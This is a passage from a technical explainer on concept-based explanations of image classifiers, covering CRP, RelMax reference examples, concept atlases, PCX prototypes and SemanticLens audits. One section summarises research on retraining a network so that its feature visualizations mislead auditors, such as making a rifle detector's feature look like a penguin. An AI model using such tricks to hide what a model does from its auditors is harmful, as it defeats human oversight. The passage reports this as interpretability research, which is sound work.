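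The first layer works directly on pixels, so its weights show which colours activate each channel. Channels 38 and 55 both have large positive weights for green, but red strongly lowers the activation of channel 38, while blue lowers that of channel 55. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and red barely affects channel 55, so that channel responds to yellow as well as green. A user who looked only at the most activating images, which are the greenest, could miss this.

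The weights confirm this independently of LRP, which makes it better evidence than the alligators. The claim that the network uses channel 55 mainly for yellow still depends on the relevance scores. A user who saw only the yellow examples might not realize that pure green also activates the channel, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both the ActMax and RelMax examples. Doing so also helped them find a watermark in the training data, when one channel's ActMax examples showed thin white lines and its RelMax examples included written characters.

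### Sum or maximum?

Channel 323 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 shows how much the choice between sum and maximum can matter. RelMax selects images with a maritime theme with either target, as does ActMax with the sum, but ActMax with the maximum mostly selects the legs of long-haired dogs. Achtibat and colleagues regard the dogs as misleading because the classes for which the channel has the most relevance on average include "reef coral", "scuba diver" and "tiger shark".

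For channel 126, one convolutional layer lower, the problem is reversed. Three of the four sets show bow ties and neckties, but ActMax with the sum gives round, orange things. The researchers explain both cases by the feature's size. Water covers large areas, so the largest activation at a single position may well come from something else. A bow tie is small, and a photograph rarely contains several, so a widespread weak response can give a higher sum than a real bow tie. An earlier study had found that the sum suited simpler features and the maximum more complex ones, but a user can't know how large a feature is before identifying it.

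To see whether this held more generally, Achtibat and colleagues compared the sets chosen by sum and by maximum for the channels in every convolutional layer of VGG-16, using the top 8 and the top 32 images. They measured how many images the two sets shared for each channel and averaged the results over each layer. The overlap was generally greater with RelMax than with ActMax. In the lower layers it was small for both methods, which isn't necessarily a fault. If a channel detects red stripes, thousands of images contain suitable patches, so two selections of eight may share no images even though all 16 show red stripes. In higher layers, where a channel might detect trumpets, fewer images are suitable, so the overlap is more informative.

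The same experiment compared RelMax with ActMax. The two methods agreed more when both used the sum than when both used the maximum, but even with the sum, the average overlap was less than 0.3, where 1 would mean identical sets. The difference seen in the case studies therefore extends beyond a few odd channels, although some of it must again come from the number of equally good candidates.

Greater overlap between the sum and the maximum shows that RelMax is more stable, which is useful when nobody knows which target to choose. It doesn't show that the examples convey the right meaning, since a method that returned the same eight photographs for every channel would also have perfect overlap. RelMax might also be more stable only because a channel has high relevance in fewer images than those in which it has high activation, so both targets choose from a smaller pool. The check on channel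 323 has a similar weakness, because the list of maritime classes also comes from relevance scores. It can confirm that the RelMax examples are typical of the channel's relevance, but not that relevance is the right measure.

### Showing only the part that matters

A whole photograph is often a poor illustration, because the feature may occupy only a small part of it. Achtibat and colleagues find the unit in the channel with the highest activation or relevance and crop the image to its receptive field, the area that can influence the unit. LRP can find this area with the flat rule, which ignores weights and activations and divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs. After the backward pass, every pixel connected to the unit has a positive score and all others have zero. The user then crops the image to a box around the positive scores. The crop may be smaller for a unit near the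 edge, because its receptive field can extend beyond the image.

In late layers, the receptive field can cover most or all of the image, so cropping may not help much. The user therefore masks the cropped example with a concept-conditional map that starts from the channel's own activations. The user smooths the map with a Gaussian filter, then blacks out the image wherever the map is below a threshold. In the published examples, the threshold is 40% of the map's highest value.

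Cropping and masking the examples can correct a wrong impression of what a channel responds to. One channel's full-size examples included a field of flowers that had no obvious connection to the rest. Cropping and masking left only some red and orange pots in the bottom left corner, and the other examples also had red or orange parts. Another channel's examples included a bird with a bright red dot on its head and a drill giving off a blue spark. The maps showed that the channel had responded to stripes on the bird's breast and to fine, hair-like sparks beside the drill. Achtibat and colleagues say in a footnote that the dot and the blue spark had distracted them too.

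Masking can also remove too much. A wide, faint area, like the dog's fur in the previous section, may have more total relevance than a small, bright one and still fall below the threshold. A channel may then look more specific than it is, so the unmasked crop is worth checking too, especially when the masked examples seem unusually neat.

### Examples for one class, or from another dataset

RelMax can produce a separate set of examples for each class, because the backward pass can start from any output. This helps with channel 457 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, whose general set contains all sorts of objects, though red seems to be important. On average, the channel contributes most to the classes "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". When Achtibat and colleagues selected examples for each class separately, they found red berries, red stripes and the red, fleshy growths on a hen's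 head. For channel 209 in the same layer, the top three classes are "thimble", "limpkin" (a speckled wading bird) and "chain mail". Seeing the three sets side by side makes it clear that they share a regular, dot-like texture and little else.

ActMax can do something similar only if the user sorts the images by class first. This requires labels, and it assumes that a strong activation in a picture labeled "hen" is related to the hen. The channel may have responded to another object in the picture, or its activation may have counted against "hen". RelMax doesn't need labels, because it measures the channel's relevance for the chosen output directly.

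The dataset limits what examples can show. In a dataset that contains only birds, a channel's top images are often of a single species, so they share a shape, several colours and a pattern of feathers, and any of these could be what the channel detects. To address this, Achtibat and colleagues added images from ImageNet to the search for two channels of their bird classifier. The more varied pictures made it easier to see that channel 10 detected red spots and channel 130 detected dots about three pixels across. Images from another dataset can also help when privacy rules prevent the use of the original data.

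A bird classifier's outputs are all bird species, so if a borrowed image shows something else, any relevance is computed for a species that isn't in the image. Such examples can be good evidence of what a channel detects but weaker evidence of how the network uses it to tell birds apart.

### Does RelMax give better examples?

For explaining a prediction, it seems sensible to prefer examples that show how the network uses a channel over examples that activate it most. *VITAL* (2025), a later paper on generating feature visualizations, notes that images made by ActMax can contain features that activate the network but are irrelevant to the unit under study, such as parts of the background. It therefore multiplies activations by relevance scores from a method such as LRP when matching the features of a synthetic image to those of real ones. This supports the reasoning behind RelMax, but *VITAL*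 generates images and doesn't establish which photographs best represent a channel.

The user study in which Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP also doesn't show whether RelMax examples explain a channel better than ActMax examples. It compared the combination of CRP maps and RelMax examples with ordinary attribution maps. No group of participants saw CRP maps with ActMax examples, so any benefit could have come from the maps, from having examples at all, or from RelMax in particular. A more direct test would show people either RelMax or ActMax examples and ask them to predict for which new images ablating the channel would change the output.

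Like any method that shows only the top few images, RelMax can hide a channel's weaker uses. Suppose a channel has 6% of the relevance in each of 50 pictures of text and 3% in each of 5,000 pictures of animals. The top eight examples will all show text, although the animals account for 50 times as much relevance in total. Class-conditional sets help if the user looks at enough classes. Looking further down the ranking or grouping the top few hundred images by similarity also helps.

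RelMax also misses images in which the channel was strong evidence against the class. These images have negative relevance, and RelMax sorts from the highest positive value downwards, so they end up at the bottom. In the keyboard example from the previous section, this would leave out the laptops that the round-button channels counted against. A user could find such cases by reversing the order.

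Finally, a person has to name what the examples have in common, and Achtibat and colleagues describe their own labels as subjective. Sometimes they couldn't find a clear one. For a photograph of a lampshade, the maps for three of the five most relevant channels were compatible with a response to either the texture of the shade or its bottom edge. For a koala, several of the top channels were located on the face, but their examples didn't make clear what the channels contributed. Neither ActMax nor RelMax guarantees that a channel has a meaning that fits into a word or two. A label that fits the examples is best treated as a hypothesis that the user can test on other images.

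### Can someone manipulate the examples?

Several studies have questioned whether feature visualization is reliable, but most of their results concern synthetic images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to an image classifier to distinguish photographs from the artificial images produced during feature visualization. With this circuit, a unit can respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization shows a doughnut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

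Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in a network that nobody had manipulated. They compared the activations from a class's visualization with those from real photographs of the class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those from photographs of unrelated classes. This is a serious objection to using synthetic images to explain how a network processes photographs. It doesn't apply to reference examples from a dataset, which are themselves photographs.

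The theoretical argument by Geirhos and colleagues is more relevant to reference examples. They prove that knowing the location and value of a function's maximum and minimum isn't enough to predict its value elsewhere without strong assumptions about the function. For most kinds of function, including neural networks in general, it isn't even enough to predict whether a new input will give a value closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proofs concern extremes over all possible inputs, so they don't apply exactly to a ranking of dataset images. But the top eight images in a dataset are also extremes, and they don't show how the channel behaves on the thousands of images ranked below them.

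In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) describe an attack that needs no extra circuit. The attacker retrains the network slightly so that the optimization, which starts from noise, ends at an image the attacker chose. In one experiment, they built a weapon detector that wrongly classified assault rifles as harmless. They then used the attack to make the visualization of the internal feature for assault rifles resemble a gentoo penguin, though the feature still detected rifles just as well. The paper describes an auditor who names features by their visualizations and then uses a method such as LRP to see which ones affected a prediction. LRP could correctly assign high relevance to the rifle feature, and the auditor would still think the model was responding to penguins.

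Reference examples from a dataset largely survived this attack, and Bareeva and colleagues recommend them as a way to detect it. They compared the 100 test images that activated the feature most before and after the manipulation, using the Jaccard coefficient (the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either). For the rifle feature it was 0.84, so about 91 of the 100 images stayed the same, and none of the 100 showed a penguin. In another network, where they had changed the visualization of the "wolf spider" output to a Dalmatian, the coefficient was 0.56, or about 72 images in common. Only one of the 100 images showed a Dalmatian, but it ranked first, so it would have misled someone who looked only at the top image. The top nine would have shown that it didn't belong.

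This robustness comes partly from the attack's training objective, which penalizes changes to the network's activations on real images. An attacker with a different objective can target the dataset examples. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) considers both dataset images and synthetic ones, and demonstrates several ways to manipulate what ActMax shows for convolutional networks. According to Bareeva and colleagues, that work shows that retraining can change dataset examples arbitrarily. Geirhos and colleagues, who recommend combining visualizations with dataset examples, cite it as a reason not to rely fully on the combination.

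These attacks target activations, so they don't directly show that someone could manipulate RelMax. But relevance depends on the same weights and on those in the layers above, and an attacker who can retrain the network can change all of them. RelMax examples may therefore not be safe from manipulation when the model comes from someone with a reason to hide what it does.

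## How are concepts mapped across an image, a class and a dataset?

A concept-conditional map covers one channel in one photograph, and a set of reference examples helps a person name that channel. An overview requires combining many such results. A late layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so one map for each pairing of channel and class would mean 512,000 maps. The available summaries hold different things fixed: one image, one channel, one class or a whole model. A claim about how a network recognizes woodpeckers in general needs evidence from many photographs of woodpeckers.

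### The concept atlas

A concept atlas is a map of one image that marks which concept has most relevance in each region. Achtibat and colleagues took the idea from the Activation Atlas, an earlier method that arranges averaged activations from millions of images on a plane to show what a network has learned. Despite the similar name, a concept atlas describes a single prediction. The procedure is as follows:

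1. Choose a class and a layer, and calculate a concept-conditional map for every channel in the layer.
2. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
3. Add up each channel's relevance within each superpixel.
4. Rank the channels separately for each superpixel.
5. Give every channel a colour. Fill each superpixel with the colour of its top channel, and overlay dots in the colour of the runner-up.
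6. Leave a superpixel blank if its relevance density, the mean relevance per pixel, is below a tenth of the highest density in the image.

Steps 3 and 4 apply the regional sum from CRP to every patch of the image. For superpixel *k*, which covers the pixels $\mathcal{I}_k$, the ranking is

$$\mathcal{B}_k = \mathrm{argsort}_c^{\mathrm{desc}}\; R_{\mathcal{I}_k}(x \mid \theta_c)$$

where $\theta_c$ contains the class and channel *c*, and argsort lists the channels from the highest sum to the lowest.

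The atlas for the Northern Flicker from the first section uses a middle layer of a ResNet34 bird classifier. The most relevant channels on the head are ones that Achtibat and colleagues named "red spot" and "black eyes". Two channels for dots cover most of the upper body. The "red spot" channel also ranks second in relevance in the tail feathers, where the network detected more red. Summed over the whole image, the dotted texture has more relevance than any other feature, although the ordinary map draws attention to the head.

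An atlas can also separate an object from its surroundings. For a photograph of a green anole, a small lizard, the most relevant channels of a late VGG-16 layer included one for lizard legs and heads, one for stone walls and one for green vegetation. Another responded to a grainy texture, and its relevance fell on both the wall and the lizard's scales. In a photograph that the network labelled "swimming trunks", the top five channels concerned the man's upper body, skin and hair and the water around him, but not the trunks. Achtibat and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model is unreliable. That is plausible, but a channel for trunks could have ranked sixth. For a hedge maze, the top five channels accounted for the paths and the green texture, but not for the relevance that the ordinary map also showed in the trees at the top and in two corners.

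### What the colours leave out

The atlas can also rank channels for each pixel instead of each superpixel. In the small network from the first section, the two versions can give $x_2$ different colours. Input $x_2$ received a relevance of 2 through $h_1$ and 1 through $h_2$, so a map that ranks channels for each input separately gives it the colour of $h_1$. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ form one region, the sums are 2 for $h_1$ and 4 for $h_2$, so both inputs take the colour of $h_2$. The single-pixel version doesn't depend on how the image is divided, but it ranks channels on very little relevance at a time. A single pixel has no area to average over, so Achtibat and colleagues estimate its relevance density by smoothing the relevance with a Gaussian filter 29 pixels wide.

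The density threshold is meant to avoid hiding concepts that are important but spread out. Averaging helps when relevance is scattered, since a few strong pixels can lift their weaker neighbours above the threshold, but it doesn't help a region that is faint throughout. In the invented dog example, the eye had a relevance of 0.02 on each of 100 pixels and the fur 0.001 on each of 5,000. If these are two regions of an atlas, the threshold is 0.002, so the fur is left blank even though its total relevance is 5 and the eye's is 2.

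The atlas also shows only the leading channels in each region, and its colours don't show how far ahead they are. In the patch of flowers below the tabby cat, discussed earlier, the top two channels had only 6.1% and 5.4% of the relevance. An atlas would colour the patch for those two and omit the channels that carried the other 88.5%. A channel that comes third in every region doesn't appear, even if it has the highest total for the whole image. Channels that counted against the class are also left out, because negative sums rank last.

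Similar channels can also split relevance between them. Suppose two "dots" channels have relevance 4 and 3 in a region, and the "red spot" channel has 5. The atlas gives the region the colour for "red spot", although the "dots" channels have 7 in total. The sums from step 3 include all three values, so readers should check them before drawing conclusions from an atlas.

### Which classes use a channel?

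The atlas for the Northern Flicker can't show whether the "red spot" channel matters for other species. To answer that kind of question, a user keeps the channel fixed and compares classes, a procedure that Achtibat and colleagues call an inverse search. For each class *y*, the user starts the backward pass from that class's output, records the relevance of channel *c*, and averages it over a set of images $X_y$:

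$$\bar{R}_c(y) = \frac{1}{|X_y|} \sum_{x \in X_y} R(x \mid \{y, c\})$$

Sorting the classes by this average lists the ones that use the channel most first. With labelled data, $X_y$ can be the photographs of class *y*. Without labels, the user can start from the output for *y* on every image, though most of the images will show something other than *y*.

The three leading classes for channel 457 in the previous section, "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", came from a ranking like this, but reference examples were needed to show that the colour red links them. For channel 126, the list itself is a useful clue. The channel's examples mostly showed bow ties and neckties, and its leading classes are "bow tie", "neck brace", "suit", "military uniform", "academic robe" and "grenadier guards". The neck brace suggests that the channel may respond to something around a neck rather than specifically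 to formal dress.

The search can also find classes for which a seemingly unused channel is relevant. Of the four button channels discussed earlier, channel 446 had little or no relevance for "remote control" or "laptop" but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Achtibat and colleagues used the same procedure to find classes that share a channel for watermarks, which is part of the evidence on shortcuts.

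However, an average can hide how relevance varies between images. A channel with a relevance of 1 in each of 100 photographs of ambulances has the same average as a channel with a relevance of 20 in five of them and 0 in the other 95. The second channel might be detecting a watermark that only a few photographs contain. If a channel's relevance is 3 in half the photographs and −3 in the other half, its average is zero, and the class appears not to use it. Differences in the size of the class scores can also affect the order, as they do with RelMax.

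The list also doesn't show which channels matter most for a class. "Strawberry" comes first among the classes for channel 457, but dozens of other channels may contribute more to that class. Finding them requires fixing the class and comparing channels, and the comparison has to keep individual photographs separate to avoid the problem with averages.

### Typical and unusual predictions within a class

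Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) propose prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*. For each training photograph of a class, PCX lists the relevance of every channel in one layer to the network's prediction. A layer with 512 channels gives a vector of 512 numbers, which describes how the network arrived at that prediction. Photographs that the network handled in a similar way have similar vectors, so they form clusters, and the centre of each cluster is a prototype.

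PCX finds the clusters by fitting a Gaussian mixture model to each class. A Gaussian distribution describes a cloud of points by its centre and by its spread in every direction, and a mixture combines several clouds:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Here $\nu$ is a vector of channel relevances, *k* is the class, $\mu_i^k$ is the centre of cloud *i*, and $\Sigma_i^k$ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each channel varies and which channels vary together. The weights $\lambda_i^k$ add up to 1. The centre of a cloud usually doesn't match any real photograph, so PCX illustrates each prototype with the training photograph closest to it.

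For a new prediction, PCX calculates $\log p^k(\nu)$, which is low when the channel relevances are unusual for the class. It then subtracts the nearest prototype:

$$\Delta_i^k(\nu) = \nu - \mu_i^k$$

Positive entries mark channels that the network relied on more than usual, and negative entries mark those it relied on less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flamingo prototype has relevances of 3 for feathers, 4 for red and 1 for water, and that a new photograph has 3, 2.5 and 2.5. Subtracting the prototype from the photograph gives 0, −1.5 and 1.5. Dreyer and colleagues describe a real flamingo photograph with this pattern. It scored as slightly less likely than usual for the class because it contained a lot of water and the bird wasn't very red. The nearest prototype stood for flamingos in water.

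Whether a difference of 1.5 is unusual depends on the spread. If the relevance of water has a standard deviation of 0.5 among similar photographs, the new photograph is three standard deviations away. If the standard deviation is 3, the difference is well within the normal range. The mixture model therefore uses covariances instead of distances alone.

### What prototypes reveal about the data

With one prototype per class, PCX can compare classes. Dreyer and colleagues compared the first 20 ImageNet classes, using a late layer of VGG-16, and found that prototypes were similar among the fish classes and among the bird classes. The prototypes for "robin" and "brambling", a finch, were 80% similar. They shared an orange-brown color, while a spotted grey and white texture was more typical of the brambling.

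When each class had several prototypes, many reflected problems in ImageNet. One group of photographs labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers, and some labelled "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage, showed buses. Other prototypes represented dogs with tennis balls, and wolves and lynxes behind fences. Some classes had so many low-resolution photographs that the network used blur as evidence for those classes.

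The "carton" class shows that prototypes and outliers can be informative in different ways. The most characteristic concept of its single prototype was a grey Chinese watermark across the whole image. A cluster of training photographs far from this prototype showed cats sitting in cartons, and for these the network used cat features as evidence for "carton". When Dreyer and colleagues allowed more prototypes, one of them represented the cat photographs.

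A method that only looked for unusual predictions could have found the cats but not the watermark, because the watermark is typical of the class. A new photograph with the same watermark would look ordinary. Closeness to a prototype is therefore reassuring only after a person has examined the prototype and decided that the reasons behind it are good. PCX reduces the number of cases a person must inspect from every prediction to a few per class.

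### How well does PCX detect outliers?

To test the method, Dreyer and colleagues used seven families of animals in ImageNet, such as terriers, snakes and primates. From each family they drew eight classes at random and fitted prototypes to them. They drew five other classes from the same family as outliers and measured how well the likelihood separated the two groups. They repeated the draw seven times for each family, which gave 49 scores per network, averaged over the network's layers.

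Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives 50%. They repeated the test with different kinds of numbers in the vectors:

| Numbers in the vector | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP relevance, epsilon rule | 70.9% | 78.8% | 82.8% |
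| LRP relevance, composite | 65.6% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| Input times gradient | 70.4% | 78.3% | 72.9% |
| Mean activation | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.2% |
| Largest activation | 54.3% | 57.7% | 57.3% |

Relevance did much better than activation for all three networks. The gap was even larger in a related test, which involved sorting photographs into the eight known classes. Relevance with the epsilon rule got 56.4% to 71.3% right, compared with 24.8% to 41.6% for mean activation and 12.5% for guessing. Part of this advantage may arise because a relevance vector depends on the class output where the backward pass begins, so it already reflects the network's prediction. Activations don't contain that information in the same form.

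The composite did worse here than the plain epsilon rule, although it generally gives better-looking and more faithful heatmaps. A rule that works well for pixel heatmaps may therefore not be the best one for comparing channels. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, multiplying activations by gradients worked almost as well as LRP, so the benefit isn't specific to LRP.

An AUC of 71% to 83% is too low for reliable detection, though the task was hard because it included telling unfamiliar terriers from familiar ones. Scores were better in higher layers and with more prototypes per class. But with more prototypes per class, the prototypes varied more when Dreyer and colleagues recalculated them on different parts of the data.

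Detecting images from an entirely different source is easier. Dreyer and colleagues used networks trained on 200 bird species to test whether PCX could pick out textures, indoor and outdoor scenes, and ImageNet photographs without birds. They compared PCX with three established detectors, which use the network's confidence in its top class, all the class scores (Energy), and the distance of the activations from their usual pattern (Mahalanobis).

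| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| PCX with mixture model | 98.0% |
| PCX with plain distance to the nearest prototype | 97.1% |
| Confidence in the top class | 92.0% |
| Energy | 87.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8% |

Energy failed badly on EfficientNet, which lowered its average. Without that network it averages about 96%, against 98.5% for PCX with the mixture model. On networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Energy was slightly better than PCX. PCX is therefore useful as a detector mostly because it matches dedicated methods while also giving reasons. In one failure, a VGG-16 network labelled a blurry photograph of a scene "Windsor tie", and PCX accepted the prediction as normal. The comparison with the prototype showed that this happened because the network had learned to associate blur with the class, since many of its training photographs of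 Windsor ties had a low resolution.

The plain distance did nearly as well as the mixture model on the bird networks, which is useful because covariances are hard to estimate. A full covariance matrix for 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, and the bird dataset has about 30 training photographs per species. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with little data, and that users must choose the number of prototypes themselves.

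### Searching a whole model

PCX summarizes how a network uses its channels, but a person still has to look at reference examples to find out what the channels mean. A ResNet50 has 2,048 channels in its last block alone. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, hand much of this work to a second model. SemanticLens collects the images that activate each channel most and uses CRP to crop them to the part that matters, which excludes pixels with less than 1% of the highest relevance. It then passes the crops to a foundation model such as CLIP, which converts both images and text into vectors and gives similar vectors to a picture and a matching description. The average of the vectors for a channel's examples represents the channel:

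$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} \mathcal{F}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of cropped examples for channel *k* and $\mathcal{F}$ is the foundation model. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 examples per channel were enough for the average to stabilize.

A user can now search the channels by typing a word. SemanticLens converts the word into a vector $\vartheta_{\text{probe}}$ and ranks the channels by

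$$s(\vartheta_{\text{probe}}, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\text{null}}, \vartheta_k)$$

where *s* is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\vartheta_{\text{null}}$ is the vector for an empty text prompt. The subtraction removes similarity that a channel would have to any text at all. To label channels, SemanticLens compares each one with a list of words and assigns the best match, or no label if nothing on the list is closer than the empty prompt.

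Users can apply CRP again to find out how a channel contributes to predictions. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "person" returned channels that Dreyer and colleagues describe as "hijab" and "dark skin". Relevance scores showed that the network used the "dark skin" channel for the class "steel drum", which raises a fairness question that the search and reference examples alone would not have raised. A search for "watermark" also found channels of a kind that earlier studies had come across more or less by chance.

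Labels also make it possible to look for missing concepts. More than a hundred channels of this network concerned dogs, but none matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford. Vectors from different networks can also be compared if the same foundation model produced them. An earlier ResNet50 with less training used the same channel for mops and for the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat. The network with more training had a separate channel for the dog.

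SemanticLens chooses its examples by activation, not relevance, so the previous section's doubts about ActMax also apply to its labels. For instance, if channel 350 of VGG-16 were labeled from the bright vehicles that activate it most, its high relevance for "alligator" would look like an error. Averaging is also a problem for polysemantic channels, because the mean of two unrelated clusters may not resemble either. Dreyer and colleagues report that such channels match the expected concepts poorly, particularly in VGG-16.

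A clarity score, the average similarity between all pairs of a channel's examples, estimates how serious this problem is for that channel. Related scores measure whether the examples fall into two distinct groups and whether two channels have similar meanings. In studies with more than 218 participants recruited online, the scores for clarity, similarity and polysemanticity correlated above 0.74 with people's judgments. This supports using a foundation model as a stand-in for a human viewer of the examples. It doesn't show that the examples represent the channel well, because the people and the model looked at the same pictures.

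### Auditing a model's reasons

In an audit, a user lists concepts that a network should use for a class and concepts that it should not. SemanticLens scores every channel by its closest match on each list, and CRP supplies the channel's relevance for the class. A channel that matches the unwanted list and has high relevance needs attention, as does a relevant channel that matches neither list.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this audit to the ImageNet class "ox". The wanted concepts included curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body. The audit found channels for some wanted concepts, such as horns and short, rough fur, but also relevant channels for palm trees, carts and what the paper calls "Indian person". In the training data, oxen often appear with farmers who use them to pull ploughs or carts. Several of these associations were first found when someone inspected channels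 that matched no label, so the method is less automatic than the paper's claim of operating "without human input" suggests.

To check that these features affected the output, the researchers generated pictures that contained them but no ox. When the pictures contained only one of the three features, such as a palm tree, the network's "ox" score separated them from real photographs of oxen almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. With all three features, the AUC fell to 0.91, which means that the generated picture scored higher than the real photograph in about 9% of pairs. "Ox" was also among the network's top five classes for more than half of these pictures. The features therefore misled the network mainly in combination. This test is stronger evidence than the audit because it depends on neither CRP nor the labels.

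An audit of 26 further classes found none whose relevant channels all matched wanted concepts. The network used snow as evidence for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". The standard is strict, since a channel can fail because the user's list was too short or the channel was too abstract to label. In the ox audit, a channel's importance was its highest relevance in any test image, so one odd photograph could make it look important. The average used in an inverse search can instead hide a channel that matters a great deal in a few images.

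The medical audit shows more clearly how far channel labels can be trusted. Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They took the wanted concepts from a dermatologists' rule covering asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and changes over time, and used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. The network had channels for valid signs such as a blue-white veil, but it also relied heavily on reddish skin, blue plasters and rulers. Reddish skin and blue plasters counted as evidence for the other conditions, while rulers had slightly more relevance for melanoma.

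They then tried two remedies. In the first, they removed 40 of the layer's 512 channels because their labels matched the unwanted concepts. In the second, they retrained the network without the affected photographs and pasted artificial plasters, rulers and similar objects at random into the remaining ones. Both remedies improved accuracy on clean images, and reported accuracy for melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when the researchers added a red tint to images of harmless conditions, the network without the 40 channels still lost more than 20% in accuracy. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the tint. Information about redness must have reached the output through channels that the labels had missed.

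## What if a concept is not a single channel?

For simplicity, Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel as one concept, but this can fail in two ways. Several channels can share a concept, as they apparently did with redness in the melanoma audit, so that no single channel has all of the concept's relevance. A channel can also be polysemantic, like channel 350 of VGG-16, which encodes both vehicles and reptiles, so that its relevance doesn't show which of its meanings mattered.

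### Channels that activate together

If two channels share a concept, they should activate at the same places in the same images. Achtibat and colleagues check this on reference examples. For each of the *k* examples of channel *q*, they list the activations of *q* at all positions as a vector $z_m^q$, do the same for another channel *p*, and average the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

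$$\cos(\phi)_{qp} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{z_m^q \cdot z_m^p}{\lVert z_m^q \rVert \, \lVert z_m^p \rVert}$$

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the cosine similarity lies between 0 (the channels never activate at the same position) and 1 (their patterns are the same up to a scale factor). For example, activations of (3, 0, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of 1, although the second channel is twice as active as the first.

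The result depends on whose examples the user looks at. Suppose *q* responds to all buttons and *p* only to round ones. On the examples of *p*, both channels are active and the cosine might be 0.9. On the examples of *q*, which include square keys, *p* is often inactive and the cosine might be 0.3. The similarity score is the average of the two, here 0.6:

$$\rho_{qp} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos(\phi)_{qp} + \cos(\phi)_{pq}\right)$$

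A plotting method called t-SNE then places similar channels close together on a plane. The score is much cruder for fully connected layers because their units have a single activation per image. The cosine is therefore 1 if both units are active and 0 otherwise, so the score only reflects how often they are active together.

In a late layer of VGG-16, this procedure produced a cluster around channel 446. Its reference examples showed typewriter and laptop keys, telephone and remote-control buttons, round dials, and roofing shingles photographed at an angle. Someone might reasonably merge the whole cluster into one concept, such as "button or small tile".

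Four channels in this cluster are the button detectors discussed earlier. Their relevances have opposite signs, which is a reason not to merge them, because a condition set with all four channels would add the relevances together. If, to use made-up values, the round-button channels (7 and 94) had relevances of 3 and 2, the keyboard channel (357) had −4 and channel 446 had 0, the total would be 1. That total suggests that buttons hardly mattered, even though they provided strong evidence both for and against the prediction.

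The evidence comes from a few channels and two classes, so it doesn't show how often similar channels have different roles.

### The relevance of a direction

A user can define a concept as a direction (a weighted combination of channels) instead of a group of whole channels. The weights can differ in size and can be negative. CRP needs a relevance score for this combination, but the usual backward pass only computes scores for individual channels.

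Let $a$ be the vector of channel activations at one position of a layer, and let $R_i$ be the relevance of channel *i* there. The relevance can be written as a product,

$$R_i = a_i c_i$$

where $c_i = R_i / a_i$, or zero if the channel is inactive. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, call $c$ the context vector. It describes how the output responds to each activation. With the plain LRP rule in a ReLU network without biases, it is simply the gradient.

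Now take a set of directions $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ that each have length 1, are at right angles to one another, and are as numerous as the channels. Chormai and colleagues insert a virtual layer that converts the activations into these directions and straight back again. The activation of direction *k* is $h_k = u_k \cdot a$, and adding up $h_k u_k$ over all directions returns the original vector $a$. The network's output therefore stays the same, but relevance now has to pass through the directions on its way down. The plain LRP rule gives direction *k* its share of each channel's relevance:

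$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{h_k u_{kj}}{a_j} R_j = h_k \sum_j u_{kj} c_j = (u_k \cdot a)(u_k \cdot c)$$

The total doesn't change, because the dot product of two vectors is the same in any set of perpendicular axes:

$$\sum_k (u_k \cdot a)(u_k \cdot c) = a \cdot c = \sum_i R_i$$

Masking all directions but one then gives a map for that direction, just as CRP does for a channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels with $a = (3, 1)$ and $c = (2, 2)$. Their relevances are 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × 2 = 2. Along the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the activations are $4/\sqrt{2}$ and $2/\sqrt{2}$, and the components of $c$ are $4/\sqrt{2}$ and 0, so the relevances are 8 and 0. For the same network, image and prediction, the channels give two concepts that account for 75% and 25% of the score, while the directions give a single concept that accounts for all of it.

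A concept's share of a prediction therefore depends on the axes chosen to describe the layer. Ordinary CRP uses the channels, which is convenient because they are already there. Conservation is no reason to prefer them, because the total is 8 for any set of perpendicular directions.

A direction can even have more relevance than the whole layer. In this example, the direction halfway between $a$ and $c$ has the most, about 8.47, and the perpendicular direction has about −0.47. Percentages of relevance are hard to interpret in such cases, because one concept receives 106% of the score.

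### Choosing directions by relevance

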